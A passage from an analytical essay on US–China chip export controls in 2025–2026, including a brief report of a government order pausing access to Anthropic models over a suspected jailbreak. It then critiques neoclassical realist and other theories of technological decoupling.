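The second Trump administration both tightened and loosened the controls on China in 2025. In April it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In May BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could violate American law, because it believed Huawei had developed them in breach of the controls. BIS also told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for sales to China.

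By then China was putting stronger pressure on the United States by restricting rare earth exports. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements and magnets containing them. Manufacturers use these magnets in car motors, electronics and weapons, and China makes most of the world's supply. Some carmakers had to stop production lines within weeks. In July BIS dropped the licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American companies. According to press reports, BIS also held back new controls on China during the tariff talks.

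Some former American officials objected that the government was now negotiating over national security decisions, which it had previously refused to do. The ZTE case suggests that this refusal was never absolute, although the ZTE ban punished past conduct. The software requirement was a new restriction, and the government lifted it after only about six weeks as part of an exchange, so China's government could reasonably conclude that restricting magnets worked.

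The same month, Nvidia said the government had promised it licences to sell the H20 to China, a reversal of earlier policy. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Opponents replied that the chips would fill a gap that Chinese manufacturers could not yet fill. In August, BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip on condition that the government received 15% of the proceeds.

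The payment created a legal problem because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 law forbids BIS from charging fees for licences. Under the later H200 policy, the government can collect the payment as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. This may avoid the constitutional objection, although the chips are imported only to be exported again.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over alleged security risks in the H20, and in August the government urged companies to avoid the chip. In September it effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product designed for China. The Congressional Research Service suggests that China may have been holding out for better chips and more disclosure of Nvidia's technology. China may also have wanted to protect demand for Huawei's chips. Chinese negotiators reportedly asked for easier access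 to high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own processors. That request fits the second explanation better, since a government that mainly wanted Nvidia's products would have had less reason to ask for memory separately.

### How chips reached the presidents' agenda

The two sides escalated again in the autumn. At the end of September, BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which targeted subsidiaries of listed companies. Ten days later, China announced much broader rare-earth controls. Some applied to goods made outside China that contained tiny amounts of Chinese material, an approach similar to the American foreign direct product rule. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and each government then suspended its newest measure for a year.

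Trump said after the same meeting that the two leaders had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not of Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In December he announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. He said the sales would support American jobs and that national security would remain protected. BIS implemented the policy through the January 2026 rule.

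The suspensions were due to expire in November 2026, so the presidents met that year with renewal undecided. Chips were convenient for Trump to bargain with because he could allow more sales or hold back a new restriction without asking Congress, and American companies would gain from the sales. Xi could offer reliable supplies of rare earths, or threaten to interrupt them. But the Chinese government was telling its companies not to buy American processors, which made an offer of them worth less. Access to chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory would probably have been worth more to China because it would help Chinese companies make their own chips, which is also why an American president would find it harder to grant.

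The bargaining also complicated the case for the controls. Selling H200s to secure a supply of magnets seems unwise if the chips would seriously help the PLA, and the earlier ban is harder to justify if they would not. An administration can reply that it is comparing two security risks, since American arms makers need rare earths too. That is a serious argument, but it depends on how much military benefit China would get from a given number of chips, and the government published no estimate of this with either the H20 decision or the H200 announcement.

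### June 2026: controls on AI models

The US government never enforced the Diffusion Rule's controls on AI models, so in early 2026 its main AI export controls still covered hardware. On 12 June, it ordered the American AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic turned off both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying immediately.

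A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The controls also apply inside the United States, where sharing controlled technology with a foreigner counts as a "deemed export". A company with foreign staff could therefore break the rules through an internal tool that sent requests to Fable 5, even if nobody had chosen that model.

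The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that keep users from misusing the model for cyberattacks. Fable 5 was available to the public with those safeguards, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of them removed, was available to a much smaller group. After reviewing a demonstration of the technique, Anthropic said it had uncovered only a few known, minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new model from any company. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in law.

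The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026), which the German broadcaster DW described as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the June order if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

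The episode was only partly about China. The order treated a British engineer the same as a Chinese one, and the apparent concern was that anyone might misuse the model. But it showed that the Commerce Department was willing to use the same legal tools on a model as on a chip. As with the H20, the department acted through a letter to one company, so other developers had no published rule for judging whether they might be next.

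### October 2026: China's draft controls on AI

China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and one aim was to prevent misuse. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface.

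Technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers is exempt. Chinese companies have won many of their foreign users by publishing open-weight models, so the draft would affect unpublished models and engineering methods more than the best-known Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The ministry therefore learns about the trade immediately and can decide later how much of it to restrict.

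The draft also gives China something new to negotiate with. Its earlier restrictions relied on its dominance of the supply of certain metals and magnets. AI technology gives it less leverage while the United States has the strongest models, but the controls could still affect American companies that build products on Chinese models. They could also keep Chinese engineering methods from competitors.

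### November 2026: the remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on Chinese use of overseas data centres on 15 November, six days after the Affiliates Rule suspension had been due to end. The stated purpose was to keep companies from getting around existing controls by renting chips in third countries. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

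BIS did not explain why it chose that wording. Its officials may have wanted to distance themselves from the rule or to show that it had high-level support. Either way, it is odd that the Treasury apparently helped to write one of the year's main restrictions, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led the 2025 trade talks with China and his department had a large stake in keeping them going.

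A scandal at Nvidia partly explains the rule's timing. Reports had linked the company's sales to Megaspeed, a data-centre firm based in Singapore, with the possible movement of chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November and then returned to the job. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But officials had been preparing it for some time, so the scandal probably affected when the rule came out more than whether they wanted one. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

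The rule also restored some of what the government had abandoned in May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster, it brought back earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that raise security, missile or arms-embargo concerns, and added Brazil and four South-East Asian countries. The Trump administration had rejected a system that ranked every country in the world, and later adopted a shorter list and a new limit on renting to Chinese companies.

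### Congress and the Nvidia hearing

Several bills, none yet law, would make it harder for a president to relax the controls or would fill gaps that BIS has left. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS require a licence for remote use of a chip, as it does for shipping one. That would give BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling rentals than the November rule, which works through the hardware. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department set standards for security mechanisms in exported chips, mainly to help locate them.

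The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers of chipmaking equipment to match American restrictions, and would extend American jurisdiction over their machines if they did not. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with foreign arms sales. This would directly limit the president's freedom to offer chips in a negotiation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, days after BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China.

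A proposed 2025 amendment to the annual defence bill would have required chip exporters to give American buyers first refusal and to certify that they had no unfilled American orders. Congress left it out of the final bill, but BIS included a similar condition about American orders in its January 2026 rule. Congress did pass a 2025 law requiring BIS to report annually on its licensing and its checks on foreign buyers. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

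The Senate Banking Committee, which handles export control legislation, questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in public on 3 December 2026. Tim Scott, its Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". He also objected to Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, blamed both Nvidia and the administration, and asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of national security.

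Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but said his company had complied with the law. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. When senators asked about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence, he said he had never given her confidential information. Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer position, a board committee on export controls and software to help detect smuggling, though Huang said no company could stop smuggling alone.

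Huang argued that the world's AI should run on American technology, but that American customers should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. The administration makes a similar case for selling H200s. His admission about smuggling makes the safeguards on such sales harder to defend, because they depend heavily on what buyers and sellers tell BIS, but it does not refute the argument for the sales.

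The administration is also under scrutiny. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Huang also told senators that Trump had called him twice during his brief absence from Nvidia and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return. These contacts give senators who doubt that the government can police Nvidia independently another reason to want the rules in a statute.

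### What stayed constant and what swung

Since October 2022, neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its best data-centre chips in China. The January 2026 rule raised the performance limit on chip exports but still excluded Blackwell processors. The US has also kept its main controls on chipmaking equipment and still argues that civilian technology in China can reach the PLA. China has pursued its 2014 goal of a complete domestic chip industry at least as consistently, whether or not American chips were easy to buy.

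US policy changed most on chips just below the most advanced. The H20 went from legal to restricted to licensed within about four months of 2025, and license applications for the H200 went from presumed denial to case-by-case review with a payment to the US government. Policy on third countries changed almost as much, from a worldwide system that never fully took effect to a narrower one eighteen months later. The US government imposed and removed restrictions on Anthropic's models within eighteen days. China went from stockpiling American chips to discouraging their purchase.

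Changes of party explain little of these policy shifts. Biden's administration tightened the controls fairly steadily, but the second Trump administration restricted the H20 and then licensed it, and dropped the Diffusion Rule and then restored part of its purpose. Officials within the government often disagreed over whether denying chips to China was worth more than selling them, and events such as the magnet shortage and the Nvidia scandal helped decide which side prevailed.

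## The neoclassical realist explanation of decoupling

American officials tightened, loosened and retightened the chip controls in 2025 and 2026, although the balance of technological power between the two countries cannot have changed direction that often. Neoclassical realists in international relations try to explain why governments respond so unevenly to the same pressure. They argue that international power determines the pressure on a state, while perceptions and domestic politics shape its response. Wu, Lee and Tangonan (2024), in *U.S. Technological Decoupling from China*, apply this theory to American policy from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. They also forecast what would come next, so their account can be tested against the events of 2025 and 2026, which they could not have known about when they wrote.

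### Power and what governments make of it

Realists start from the fact that no government stands above states. Each state has to provide for its own security, and what it can do depends largely on its power relative to others. Structural realism, which Kenneth Waltz set out in 1979, explains broad patterns in world politics from the distribution of power alone and leaves out differences inside states. It predicts, for instance, that great powers tend to arm against a rising rival. Waltz did not think such a theory could explain why a particular government chose a particular policy, and he doubted that anyone could build a theory that did.

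Rose (1998), in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, gave the name "neoclassical realism" to the work of a group of scholars who sought to explain the foreign policies of individual states. They agreed with Waltz that relative material power comes first. Over the long run, states will seek more influence abroad as they grow stronger and less as they weaken. But officials must notice a change in power before they can respond to it, and they must then raise money and people from their own society. Officials' perceptions and the state's ability to raise these resources are therefore "intervening variables", domestic factors through which international pressure affects policy.

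This makes the timing of policy hard to predict from power alone. Rose describes how officials around 1900 responded haltingly to Britain's relative decline, partly because each department judged it separately and relied on simple numbers that were familiar rather than appropriate. Slow trends may also go unnoticed until a single event makes them obvious. In one of the books Rose reviewed, Thomas Christensen argues that the Truman administration did not recognise how weak Britain had become until 1947, and that the shock pushed it towards containing the Soviet Union.

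A state's response to a threat also depends on which domestic actors define it and whether they agree. In the model Lobell (2009) sets out in *Threat assessment, the state, and foreign policy*, officials and powerful groups in society watch particular parts of a rival's strength, such as its navy or an export industry, as well as the total. Growth in one part may threaten some groups and benefit others. A government whose supporters agree on the threat can respond quickly, while a divided one tends to respond late or half-heartedly. American chip policy involves such a division, since Chinese demand for processors worries defence officials and is worth billions of dollars to Nvidia.

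Norrin Ripsman, Jeffrey Taliaferro and Steven Lobell later sorted the intervening variables into four groups in their book *Neoclassical Realist Theory of International Politics* (2016):

- leader images, the beliefs that a president and a few senior officials hold about a rival and the world
- strategic culture, the assumptions about security that officials and the public share
- state-society relations, meaning how far the government and important social and economic groups agree, and how much the government can ask of them
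- domestic institutions, the rules that determine who can make, delay or block a policy

Broadly, they expect leader images to matter most in a crisis, when a few people must decide quickly, and institutions and relations with society to matter more when policy takes months or years. According to Messmer's review of the book, they criticise earlier work for explaining only anomalies or individual foreign policies. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, writes that they want to explain everything from behaviour in short crises to long-term changes in the international system.

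### A rich country that stayed at home

Fareed Zakaria's study of the United States after its Civil War, which Rose also reviewed, shows how the two kinds of realism differ. American wealth grew enormously in the decades after 1865, until the United States was perhaps the richest country in the world. But for much of that time the government turned down most of its chances to expand, and it remained less active abroad than the European powers. A theory that derives policy directly from power would predict that American influence abroad would grow at about the same pace as American wealth.

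Zakaria examined dozens of opportunities for the United States to expand its influence abroad. Presidents and secretaries of state repeatedly tried to turn the country's wealth into influence, but they had a tiny central bureaucracy and could not get men or money from the state governments or society. He distinguishes national power, which is all of a country's resources, from state power, the portion its government can use. In the 1880s and 1890s the federal government grew, mainly to deal with problems that industrialization had caused at home. By the mid-1890s the executive could bypass Congress or push it into expansion, and American influence spread quickly after the victory over Spain in 1898.

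Structural realism can explain why a rich country eventually became a great power, but it has more trouble explaining the delay. Zakaria also found that the United States usually pulled back when it faced real threats and became more active as it grew safer. This is a particular problem for the version of structural realism that says states act mainly in response to threats.

Structural realists have a good answer, though. In *Neoclassical Realism and Its Critics* (2018), an exchange of letters with Fiammenghi and others, Sebastian Rosato and Joseph Parent report that great powers between 1816 and 1990 responded promptly to one another's military buildups and innovations about 80% of the time. If so, domestic variables have to explain only the remaining fifth, and scholars who study late responses may have picked the exceptions. But Rosato and Parent counted arms programmes and the copying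 of military methods. The 80% figure may not apply to export controls, because these deny technology to a rival and cost the government's own companies sales.

### Four periods of American policy

Wu and colleagues' version of the theory has one cause, one intervening variable and one outcome. The cause is the gap in technological power, which they measure mostly by international patent applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor seek protection in many countries with one filing. They count China as a rising technological power once it reaches 40% of the leader's total, a threshold they take from a 2005 book on China's rise by the Chinese scholars Yan Xuetong and Sun Xuefeng.

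The intervening variable is how the US government sees Chinese technology. If it sees China as a collaborator, it perceives no threat and sees room for joint work. If it sees China as a competitor, it perceives a threat to American supremacy and believes it has to compete to keep its lead. If it sees China as a challenger that might overtake the United States in some fields, it tries to contain China.

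The outcome they explain is American policy, which they sort by whether the United States acts alone or with allies, and by whether it restricts only American companies and people or foreign ones too. They call a policy multilateral only if the United States forms an exclusive technology alliance against China. If it merely presses other countries to follow an American rule, they call the policy unilateral.

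The table gives their results. The patent ratios are for 2012, 2016, 2020 and 2021. The allied total covers the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada) plus South Korea and Taiwan.

| Period | China's patents as % of US | China's patents as % of US and allies | US view of China | US policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and first Obama term | 35.9 | 11.2 | Collaborator | No decoupling |
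| Second Obama term | 76.1 | 25.2 | Collaborator, "with alert" | Unilateral, aimed at US actors |
| First Trump term | 117.9 | 37.0 | Competitor | Unilateral, aimed at US and foreign actors |
| Biden | 116.7 | 37.2 | Challenger | Multilateral, aimed at US and foreign actors |

The history behind the first row begins with cooperation in 1979, when the two countries signed a science and technology agreement after establishing diplomatic relations. In the 1980s the United States lifted its ban on exporting some military equipment to China and allowed more technology transfers, and in the 1990s it relaxed controls on high-performance computers and chips. Cooperation was less steady than this account suggests, because the United States suspended arms exports to China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 and never resumed them.

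George W. Bush's administration treated China as a partner against terrorism. It responded to foreign competition mainly by supporting American research and education, through an initiative in 2006 and a law in 2007. Under Barack Obama, the United States and China started a regular innovation dialogue in 2010, set up joint research centres and exchanged young scientists. American companies designed products and supplied the critical components, while Chinese factories did much of the assembly.

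China's patent applications then grew quickly, passing 40% of the American total in 2014 and 76% in 2016. In 2015 the Chinese government published Made in China 2025, a plan for ten areas of technology, including integrated circuits and robotics. The Obama administration still welcomed China's rise in its 2015 National Security Strategy, although it said it remained alert to Chinese military modernization. The innovation dialogue continued. The main restrictions Wu and colleagues record for these years are anti-dumping duties on Chinese solar products, which reached 165% in 2014.

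China overtook the United States in patent applications in 2019. Trump's 2017 strategy had accused China of stealing intellectual property to narrow the gap unfairly. Wu and colleagues argue that his administration acted alone to punish this behaviour, and targeted foreign actors because Huawei sold its equipment worldwide. Biden's 2022 strategy went further and called China the only competitor that both intended to reshape the international order and increasingly had the power to do so.

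They classify Biden's policy as multilateral largely because of two groupings. The Quad, made up of the United States, Japan, India and Australia, set up a technology working group in 2021. The administration also promoted "Chip 4", which would unite the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan on semiconductors. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52.7 billion for the American semiconductor industry and barred recipients from building or expanding advanced chip factories in China for ten years.

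As further evidence that policy hardened, Wu and colleagues count the notices in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that cite Chinese names on the Entity List. They find 21 in Bush's two terms, 73 in Obama's first term, 104 in his second, and a nearly fivefold increase under Trump. By October 2022, the list held 889 Chinese entities.

### Problems with the evidence

The study shows that power alone explains little of the timing of US policy. China's patent ratio more than doubled during Obama's second term while policy hardly changed, and the ratio was almost flat from 2020 to 2021 while policy did change. Bateman, working from different material, gives a similar chronology, in which a new American techno-nationalism, the view of technology as a struggle between states rather than a neutral market, took shape in Obama's second term and became policy under Trump. Something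 inside the US government evidently delayed the response, but the study may not have measured it.

Patent counts are a poor guide to who can make advanced chips. They cover every field, give a trivial invention the same weight as an important one, and leave out much of chipmakers' best knowledge, which is kept secret. When China overtook the United States in patent applications, its factories had no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Wu and colleagues themselves report that mainland China could make only middle- and low-end chips. An American official worried about military computing in 2020 would have seen that China was far behind. The 2022 controls make more sense as an attempt to exploit a large lead in chips than as a response to losing the lead in patents.

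The 40% threshold is also doubtful. It comes from work on national power in general, and Wu and colleagues justify adopting it by explaining why technology matters, without showing why 40% is the right figure. The choice makes little difference in the comparison with the United States, because any threshold between 36% and 76% would put the crossing in Obama's second term.

It matters a great deal in the comparison with the United States and its allies combined, which seems more relevant to an alliance policy. In that comparison, China never reached 40%, so by the study's own rule China's technological strength was still relatively small when American policy was harshest. This result depends on including Taiwan, which does not belong to the patent treaty. For Taiwan, the study uses applications to the island's own patent office, which are not comparable with international filings. Without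 Taiwan, the same data put China just over the threshold in 2020, at 41.2%.

A deeper problem is that Wu and colleagues measure threat perception mostly from National Security Strategies, which come from the same administrations whose policies the perceptions should explain. Biden's strategy came out on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS announced its chip controls. It may record what officials believed, or it may justify a decision they had already made. Trump's 2017 strategy is better evidence because it preceded most of his restrictions, but a government planning to restrict trade has a reason to describe the other country as a threat first. Records of private meetings, or intelligence assessments by people who had no part in the policy, would be a fairer test.

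It is also unclear whose perception this is. Bateman describes three camps in the American debate. Restrictionists, including many national security officials, think technology ties mostly favour China. Cooperationists, including many businesses, think the ties mostly benefit the United States. Centrists want narrow restrictions together with large investments at home. Wu and colleagues cite this split to reject the idea that a domestic consensus caused decoupling, yet they attribute a single view of China to each administration. Their study therefore doesn't address Lobell's question about what happens when domestic actors disagree, although it cites his work.

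The study has only four cases, each with its own label. Its three levels of perception become four when it adds "with alert" to "collaborator" for Obama's second term, and policy also takes four values. This leaves little room for a mismatch between perception and policy.

Some of the coding is also hard to reconcile with the study's own figures. Entity List citations more than tripled between the Bush years and Obama's first term, which the study codes as having no decoupling, and rose by about 40% in his second, which it codes as the start of decoupling. The first solar duties date from December 2012, before the second term started, and were meant to protect American manufacturers from cheap imports.

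The study omits a much better example from Obama's second term. In 2015 BIS put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List over suspected nuclear weapons work, and Intel could not supply processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The Obama administration was already restricting advanced chips for military reasons seven years before the 2022 controls, while it officially welcomed China's rise.

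### The forecast and the rules of 2026

Wu and colleagues wrote before the 2024 election and expected much the same policy from Biden or Trump. If China kept advancing and the United States still saw it as a significant threat, they expected harsher measures, taken with allies and aimed at both American and foreign actors. They doubted that allies such as South Korea, which sent 60% of its semiconductor exports to China, would cooperate faithfully. They thought the restrictions would probably spread to electric vehicles, and in May 2024 the Biden administration announced a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars.

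Contrary to the forecast, the January 2026 rule made H200 sales to China easier. The forecast was conditional, so a defender could say that the United States no longer saw China as the same kind of threat. In its National Security Strategy, published in December 2025, the second Trump administration discussed China largely in terms of trade and hoped for a mutually advantageous economic relationship, though it also aimed to deter a war over Taiwan. By the study's method, that would count as a milder perception of threat. But Trump announced the H200 sales the same month, so again the same administration produced the document and the policy at the same time. It also kept Blackwell chips and advanced chipmaking machines out of China, which suggests that it was still worried.

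The November 2026 rule fits the forecast better because it was harsher and affected foreign data-centre operators. But the United States wrote it alone, and it imposed new licence requirements on exports to Singapore, Malaysia and other countries whose help Washington needed against smuggling. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, the rule therefore belongs with Trump's first-term policy rather than Biden's. So does the AI Diffusion Rule, even though Biden's officials wrote it in January 2025. It rewarded close allies, but it was an American regulation rather than an agreement with them.

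The forecast was wrong about direction in January but right about it in November, and it was wrong about allies both times. A theory that assigns each administration one perception could hardly have done better, because the same administration moved in both directions within ten months.

Rose offers a way to defend the theory. He expected international power to limit the range of policies open to a government without determining which one it picks. The ban on Nvidia's best chips and the main controls on chipmaking machines have survived a change of president, as one would expect under steady pressure from a rising rival, though structural realists would expect it too. Selling the H200 was within that range, and Nvidia, Chinese buyers and Congress were arguing about whether to do it.

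### Adding more variables

Trump's view of trade, a leader image, is an obvious possible explanation for that choice. He defended the H200 sales partly on economic grounds, so he evidently saw chips as something to sell as well as withhold. Wu and colleagues reject explanations based on a president's personality because Biden, a very different man, continued and intensified Trump's policy. That was a fair argument about 2021, but it does not apply to 2025 and 2026, when the same president both tightened and loosened policy. A fixed view of trade cannot explain the reversal either, because it fits both policies. In 2018 a Chinese scholar whom Wu and colleagues cite attributed Trump's hostility towards China to economic nationalism, which could also explain why he later allowed chip sales to China.

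Companies' access to the president belongs under state-society relations. Access seems to fit the administration's decision to open the way for H200 sales, which came when Nvidia's Jensen Huang could reach Trump directly. It fits the later tightening of the rules less clearly. The tightening came after the Megaspeed scandal had weakened Nvidia, but officials had been preparing the November rule for some time, and Trump's calls to Huang during the scandal do not suggest that Huang had lost his access.

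Rivalry between agencies might explain why the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the November rule, but only in hindsight. The Treasury had a stake in the trade talks with China, so a prediction based on each department's interests would probably have been wrong about the Treasury.

China's control of rare earths may explain the loosening better than any of these factors, and it is not a domestic variable. The magnet shortage of 2025 revealed a kind of power that patent counts do not measure. A structural realist could argue that the United States made concessions because it found China stronger than it had assumed. This explanation would require a better measure of power but no additional domestic factors. It accounts less well for the United States tightening its rules in November 2026, when China still dominated the supply of magnets.

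Critics have long worried that neoclassical realists can choose their variables too freely. Rose admitted that perceptions might look like "a giant fudge factor" for cases where policy and power diverge. Meibauer, Desmaele and colleagues (2020) report in *Forum* that scholars have since used regime type, media pressure, national identity and many other variables. *Neoclassical Realism and the Domestic Level* argues that neoclassical realists add domestic factors unsystematically, and its subtitle calls this a "variable parade".

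In the letters of Fiammenghi and colleagues, Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman write that leaders put security first, but that those in immediate danger of losing power may temporarily give up some security if they believe the damage will not be too great. Kevin Narizny replies that "immediate" has no clear meaning in a country with congressional elections every two years, and that a condition based on the leader's own beliefs makes the argument unfalsifiable. Trump approved the H200 sales less than a year before the midterm elections and said national security would remain protected. The exception could explain his decision, but if he had refused, the rule that leaders put security first would have explained that too.

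Some neoclassical realists answer that a better explanation matters more than a pure theory. They have a point about history, because a historian using their approach would try to find out who wanted the November rule and what those people believed about China. Forecasting is harder because they must choose their variables before they know the outcome.

Neoclassical realists may find an explanation in American institutions. Bateman notes that the law lets officials restrict technology by invoking elastic ideas such as "national security" or "the public interest". With so much discretion and no one able to veto the sales, Trump could settle the H200 question largely by himself even without a crisis, contrary to what Ripsman, Taliaferro and Lobell would lead one to expect. If domestic institutions matter as much as neoclassical realists think, a law that gave Congress a veto, such as the proposed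 AI OVERWATCH Act, should make loosening export controls rarer, whatever the president thinks about trade. If sales continued at the same rate under such a law, neoclassical realists would have to give up that explanation.

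## Other explanations of decoupling

Other scholars emphasize a single cause more than neoclassical realists do, which makes their explanations easier to test. Three American rules are useful for testing them because two tightened policy (October 2022 and November 2026) and one loosened it (January 2026). A good explanation should also account for China's decisions, some of which came years before the chip controls.

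### Power and threat

Structural realists expect states to worry about relative gains. A sale that benefits both countries can still harm the seller if the buyer gains more military strength from it than the seller gains from the money. They therefore expect a leading state to deny a rising rival the technology it needs to catch up. Power transition theorists make a similar prediction. A. F. K. Organski, who founded the school in 1958, argued that war is most likely when a rising and dissatisfied state catches up with the dominant one, so the dominant state has reason to slow its rival while the rival is still behind. *Great Power Rivalry in the 21st Century* (Löchel and Tang, 2024) uses game theory to study how likely such a war is between China and the United States.

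The export controls of October 2022 are consistent with both schools. According to Cutter's *Navigating Chip War*, their stated purpose was to keep China from being even a "fast follower", one or two generations behind the United States. China would still have been a good customer two generations behind, so officials were evidently thinking more about relative position than profit.

The H200 decision is harder for structural realists to explain, because China had not become weaker. They could say that selling older chips keeps China dependent, but then their theory is consistent with both selling the chips and refusing to. They already disagree about method. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* (Woods, 2024) notes that John Mearsheimer, the best-known "offensive" realist, would consider the American restrictions overdue, while Dong Jung Kim starts from the same theory and considers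 them misplaced.

Structural realism explains China's early decisions well. Structural realists expect a rising state to want its own chip industry even if nobody is threatening it, because a rival could cut off its supply later. China made building such an industry a goal in 2014, when its companies could still buy most American chips freely.

Stephen Walt's "balance of threat" theory, proposed in the 1980s, holds that states respond to threats rather than to power alone. A state looks dangerous if it is strong, close, well armed for attack and apparently aggressive. The theory explains why the United States restricts China but works with the Netherlands, which also controls technology that American companies need. It also fits the emphasis in 2022 on the Chinese military.

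The two decisions of 2026 fit Walt's theory badly, because the threat from China would have had to fall by January and rise again by November. Trump saw no such rise, and the day after BIS released the November rule he described "a very good relationship with China right now", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). China's magnet controls of April 2025 fit the theory better, since they came two days after Trump's tariffs.

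### Chokepoints

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that the international networks companies build come to depend on a few hubs. New participants tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, and the best-connected companies learn the most from experience. Nobody designs these hubs for coercion, but a government with legal authority over one can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else.

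The government also needs suitable institutions at home. Through financial messaging, which banks use to send one another payment instructions, the United States and its allies could both collect information and exclude other countries. On the internet, the US government could make American companies hand over information but had no institutions for excluding other countries, a difference that market size alone would not explain.

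Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only in passing, but chips fit their account fairly well. The foreign direct product rule gives BIS legal authority over what nearly every advanced chip factory makes. The October 2022 controls are a clear case of the chokepoint effect. The November 2026 rule adds something like the panopticon effect, because it requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users, according to ABC News.

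Farrell and Newman are better at explaining which governments can use a chokepoint to coerce others than at explaining when they will. The United States had most of its advantages in chip design and equipment long before 2022, so something else must explain why it imposed the controls that year. The controls may also be weaker than they look. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) questions whether controls on China will be as potent as their advocates claim, using lessons from CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc.

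China also has chokepoints. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes Chinese licensing of rare earths as part of a contest in which both sides now have leverage. China's leverage could explain why the United States eased its controls in January 2026, but it only partly supports Farrell and Newman's argument. They distinguish power over a network from simple dependence on another country's goods, and rare-earth magnets look more like a case of simple dependence. They were also arguing against liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who thought coercion was less effective between countries that depend on each other. The truce over chips and magnets looks much like what Keohane and Nye expected.

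### National industry

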